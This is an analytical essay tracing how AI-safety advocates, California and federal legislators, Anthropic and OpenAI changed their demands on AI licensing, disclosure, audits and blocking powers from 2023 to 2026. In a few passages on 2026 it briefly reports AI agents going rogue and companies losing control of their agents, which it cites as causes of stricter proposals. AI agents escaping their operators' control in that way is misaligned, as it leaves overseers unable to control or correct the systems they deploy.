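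The July FRONTIER Act treats open models better than a strict licensing regime would. A developer that published a model's weights would have to publish a new report on the risks, but it would not need permission or have to guarantee how others would use the model. The Secretary could still block the release if the danger was imminent. Under MONITOR, approval of an open model would depend largely on what evidence the government required, because no developer can promise to control weights after publishing them.

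None of the three answers limits the government's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use an emergency order to stop another agency's lawful use of a dangerous model. This may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears a powerful start-up or laboratory, but anyone who shares Howard's fear of the state would still have reason to worry, even if every company were treated fairly.

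## Concession, tactical retreat or change of belief

Advocates lowered their demands twice, and the causes differed. Licensing lost most of its support between the summer of 2023 and early 2024, when Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 without it. After Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, advocates in California and New York also gave up the duty of care, the audits and the power to stop risky releases. In 2026 many of them asked for more again, which is some evidence of what they had wanted all along.

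### Eight positions from 2023 to 2026

A cell is empty where the actor has no known public position on legislation for that year.

| Actor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Tiered federal licensing | SB 1047 | Sponsored SB 53 | Binding federal standards, mandatory audits | Disclosure adds safety with little restriction; in 2026, AI incidents and whistleblowers |
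| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | | SB 1047 | | Binding federal standards, mandatory audits | In 2026, AI incidents and whistleblowers |
| Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause, then federal licensing | SB 1047 | Ban on superintelligence | Binding federal standards, mandatory audits | In 2026, AI incidents and whistleblowers |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | | Worldwide halt to frontier development | International halt, prepared by an "off-switch" | International agreement | Superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it |
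| Daniel Kokotajlo | | Transparency, whistleblower protection | Warned about concentrated power | Binding federal standards, mandatory audits | In 2024, the public knew too little; in 2026, AI incidents and whistleblowers |
| Scott Wiener | Outline of a safety bill | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Predicted that audits could return | SB 1047's liability could not become law |
| Anthropic | | Published safety plans, with few state powers before harm | Disclosure law | Government power to block models | The risks were unclear before and are clear now |
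| OpenAI | Licensing agency | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed prior approval and SB 53 | Mandatory federal testing, without power to block | Regulation could go too far and slow innovation |

Only Encode clearly moved from supporting licensing to supporting disclosure. The Future of Life Institute asked for something much stricter three weeks after SB 53 became law. MIRI's goal hardly changed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Kokotajlo have no known position on licensing from 2023, so they may never have supported it.

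### Doubts about licensing before the veto

Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, helped organize two workshops that August on how a licensing regime could work. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) recalls that licensing had been the standard recommendation "for months" among policy people worried about existential risk. The organizers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at the time, but she does not list their reasons. The workshops took place 13 months before Newsom's veto, so the organizers' doubts were not an excuse for losing in California.

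Toner's 2025 essay adds the argument that preventing a catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not be a success. She borrows a distinction from the writer Virginia Postrel between "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, and "stasis", where people value control and those with new ideas must justify them to boards. Toner counts licensing among the AI safety movement's proposals that went against dynamism, though she does not consider AI safety inherently opposed to it. She prefers transparency, which gives people information to act on as they choose, and outside audits, which make companies' promises more credible.

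However, Toner says that advocates only fairly recently began to treat concentrated power as a reason to doubt centralized solutions. She credits Kokotajlo with promoting the idea and dates the first drafts of his essay on it to mid-2024. By then licensing had lost most of its support. Jeremy Howard had made the same argument publicly in July 2023, and it may have persuaded some advocates early, but Toner's account suggests that practical doubts did more at first to turn advocates away from licensing. The argument about power probably helped to keep licensing from regaining support.

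Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, described his own change of mind in June 2024, while SB 1047 was still moving through the legislature. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarizes his essay, which appeared in his newsletter *Import AI*. In 2019 OpenAI had at first released only part of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. Clark wrote that people did eventually misuse language models in all these ways, but much later than OpenAI had expected, with far better models, and so far with less serious effects.

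Clark concluded that people who correctly foresee a danger can still be badly wrong about its timing and severity. A law designed around a prediction may therefore do harm if the prediction is wrong. Holding back GPT-2 had also provoked other developers to build and release similar models. By his rough, conservative estimate, the cost of training such a model had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years. If costs kept falling at that rate, someone could repeat the hypothetical company's $200 million training run five years later for $1 million. A licensing agency would then have to supervise many more developers or let them go unlicensed.

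He also objected to licensing because of the power it would give the state. He argued that governments rarely give powers back, so the powers they receive today are the least they will have in the future. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licenses to develop AI, obstacles to large open models and a worldwide shutdown, and wrote that "we should be afraid of the power structures encoded by these regulatory ideas". He remained confident in one proposal from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

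Clark comes closer than anyone else at the organizations in the table to fully accepting the concentration objection. He still thought strong rules might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. He also warned his colleagues that many of their ideas were unpopular, which is a tactical argument, and he worked for a company that a licensing agency would have regulated. His essay does not say he ever supported licensing, so it better explains why someone close to the safety movement opposed the idea than why its supporters dropped it.

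### Smaller demands after the veto

In October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener explained the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He described SB 1047 as a liability law and said, "That didn't fly." He had started SB 53 with the two parts of SB 1047 that he considered least controversial.

By his own account, SB 53 was mostly a tactical retreat. He gave no sign that he had come to see SB 1047 as a mistake. He cited polls showing almost 80 percent support for it, called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said it had cost him supporters. He did not give fear of concentrated power as a reason for asking for less. However, he said legislators should make the right policy wherever the political pendulum is, which is hard to reconcile with choosing provisions because they were uncontroversial.

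Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, gives a different reason on an undated page on the group's website. He argues that transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction", and he thanks critics such as Dean Ball for asking how officials could abuse a policy. He does accept part of the concentration objection. But he had worked for SB 1047, which was more restrictive, and he was still defending mandatory audits after the attack on Hugging Face. He evidently thought disclosure was useful but not enough.

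Ball had also moved toward the advocates. In a podcast discussion after the veto, published by Lawfare, he said that making safety plans transparent was one of the smart ideas to come out of SB 1047. Advocates looking for a bill that could pass therefore knew that at least one prominent critic already liked part of the old one, and they could pursue that part without agreeing with him about the rest.

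In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more than disclosure and gave two reasons for having supported it earlier. He wrote that many safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency, export controls on chips and data about jobs because these "have felt like all that was possible". Most policymakers, he explained, still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. His second reason was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork while missing the real risks.

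Anthropic had already made an argument similar to the second reason to California legislators in July 2024. A month later it told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and in October it wanted governments to act within 18 months. Those 18 months ended in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. It asked for blocking power two months later. Anthropic probably believed what it was saying, since it said in advance when it would probably want stronger rules and then asked for them on time.

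Anthropic's weaker July 2025 framework fits this account less well, because AI models had become more capable by then. Amodei's first reason explains it better, since Congress had just debated whether to stop states from regulating AI. His essay is also only indirect evidence about advocates outside Anthropic, because he did not speak for them.

### How much the concentration objection explains

The amendments to SB 53 spared smaller companies and limited officials' discretion, as one would expect of a concession. But Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had already exempted cheaper models and included CalCompute. He had therefore taken the objection about smaller developers seriously from the start, so it cannot explain why SB 53 was so much weaker.

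The objection also didn't justify exempting the richest companies, yet both states dropped the audits for them, and New York also dropped the release ban. Lobbying, the cost of the audits and the need for a governor's signature explain these changes better.

The objection influenced the proposals of 2026 more clearly. The framework summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending threshold would cover a rich start-up with nothing to sell, which SB 53 treats as a small developer. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models only for four kinds of danger, with protection against political favoritism. The FRONTIER Act also limits the power it grants, whereas the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill left much more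 to its agency's discretion.

By 2026, some people were asking for both more government power and stricter limits on it. They accepted that officials might abuse that power, but no longer saw this as a reason to do without it. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, also worries about the state. According to Qureshi, she increasingly fears that the executive branch will understand the power of AI before Congress and the courts do. That fear is compatible with strict rules for companies, which Encode asked for in September.

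These limits did not end suspicion of AI companies. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Any advocates and companies that hoped modest laws or careful exemptions would satisfy such critics were mostly disappointed.

### What the demands of 2026 reveal

Advocates' demands rose in 2026, as the tactical reading predicts, but Mythos and the summer's incidents could also have changed minds.

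Statements from before April 2026 are better evidence for deciding between the two explanations, because neither Mythos nor the incidents could have influenced them. Wiener had included audits in SB 53, but the legislature removed them. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could eventually return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). This is strong evidence of a tactical retreat on audits, because he expected a new governor to make them possible, which suggests that politics had stopped him from requiring them.

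The case for a tactical retreat is much weaker for licensing. Encode and the Future of Life Institute both supported licenses in 2023, but the letter they signed in September 2026 did not ask for them. The later proposal to require approval before release came from Senator Adam Schiff. The alarm of 2026 would have been a good chance for these groups to demand licenses again if they had only been waiting for one.

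However, the letter set out a minimum, so its signatories may have wanted more. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed it as an individual four months after Clearer Thinking interviewed him about a much more ambitious plan in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). His signature shows that he thought the letter's demands would help, but it shows very little about how much more he wanted.

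Kokotajlo is a better example of someone whose reasons could have led him from disclosure to stronger rules. In 2024 he and Ball wrote that the public knew too little to decide whether to regulate AI. They also discussed their proposal in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. If lack of knowledge was the reason to begin with disclosure, evidence that companies were losing control of their agents was a good reason to go further. But he had feared a catastrophe long before 2026, so the new evidence may have changed what he thought other people would accept more than what he believed.

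The advocates who expected disclosure to lead to better rules were right that evidence would change the debate, but most of that evidence came from voluntary statements, outside investigators and whistleblowers, and little came from disclosure laws.

A lasting change of belief should also show in the design of later proposals. None of the leading bills of 2026 revived the Center for AI Policy's system of four permits. The FRONTIER Act's mix of disclosure, private assessors and emergency orders suggests that many people had come to prefer a different kind of regulator. But the bill is weak evidence about advocates' beliefs, because members of Congress wrote it and needed votes for it. The Center had switched to private auditors to win over Republicans, so the same design can reflect either tactics or a change of belief.

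### Altman's reversal and the AI companies

OpenAI changed its position more sharply than any of the advocacy groups. In 2023, Altman's "number one" recommendation to the Senate was a licensing agency, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, notes that Altman wanted the agency to be able to revoke the licenses of companies that did not meet safety standards.

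Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered, according to the *Transcript* by Lima-Strong (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company had proposed licensing two years earlier, agreed and warned against pre-approval requirements, including those imposed by states. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described the executives as pressing for minimal regulation and maximum government support.

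Cruz's wording made the idea easy to reject, since few people would defend a "heavy-handed" process, but Altman also gave reasons. He argued that American influence depended on making the products people around the world most wanted, and that rules on data or products could let someone else take the market. He complained that OpenAI's new products reached Europe months late because of a long approval process. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

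None of these answers addressed the charge that licensing would favor companies like OpenAI. Altman was worried about speed and foreign competition, so his reversal was not a concession to critics such as Howard. But it removed one of the strongest political arguments for licensing, that a leading company had asked for it.

Support had also fallen among senators. Schatz told the witnesses that he didn't think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval. SB 1047 had required no license, but Cruz still described it as a "California DMV for AI model registration". The hearing came after Wiener had introduced SB 53, so it cannot have caused his retreat, but it shows how little support a licensing bill would have had in Congress that spring. Even Blumenthal and Hawley did not require licenses in the bill they introduced that September.

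In 2026 OpenAI accepted more regulation but still opposed prior approval. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, called for a federal framework based on the state laws and for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models. The blueprint would require testing for the most capable models, but CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. That week, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman was taking the same message to Congress.

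By mid-July OpenAI also supported independent audits, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), a post by its head of global affairs. Lehane wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions about AI, "not solely" the leading laboratories. Two weeks later, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quoted him as saying he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony, but he thought lawmakers had found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. He did not mention that, after that testimony, he had told lawmakers prior approval would be disastrous.

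Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by then. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment, a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's. Commercial interests do not fully explain the difference, since both companies could afford the testing and would face the same delays. Either company could also gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that large laboratories already performed the duties OpenAI was asking for, while a smaller company might have to build a department to meet them.

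Anthropic, OpenAI and the legislators who wrote the state bills all asked for less in 2025 than they had a year or two earlier, and for more in 2026. Their interests and views of the danger differed, so private changes of mind are unlikely to explain the shared timing. The political climate and the events of 2026 affected all of them.

### A changing coalition

A movement can also change its demands when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. This explains little of the change from SB 1047 to SB 53, because many of the same people worked on both bills. Wiener wrote both, and Encode campaigned for both. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he led the collaboration with Wiener and Encode, according to Encode's profile *Nathan Calvin*. He later moved to Encode, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Nathan Calvin* calls him a central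 figure behind SB 53.

Changes in who supported licensing explain more of its decline. Its most prominent supporters in 2023 were OpenAI, Microsoft and a few senators, and both companies had turned against prior approval by May 2025. The Center for AI Policy, which still supported permits, closed that year.

New members may also have contributed to the stronger demands of 2026. Broader groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the September letter. Long before Mythos, their supporters would have been familiar with its complaints about technology companies that set their own rules. The letter also mentioned safety requirements for children's chatbots, which SB 53 does not cover. Some of the pressure for binding standards therefore came from organizations that had never asked for AI licenses, so they were not reversing an earlier retreat.
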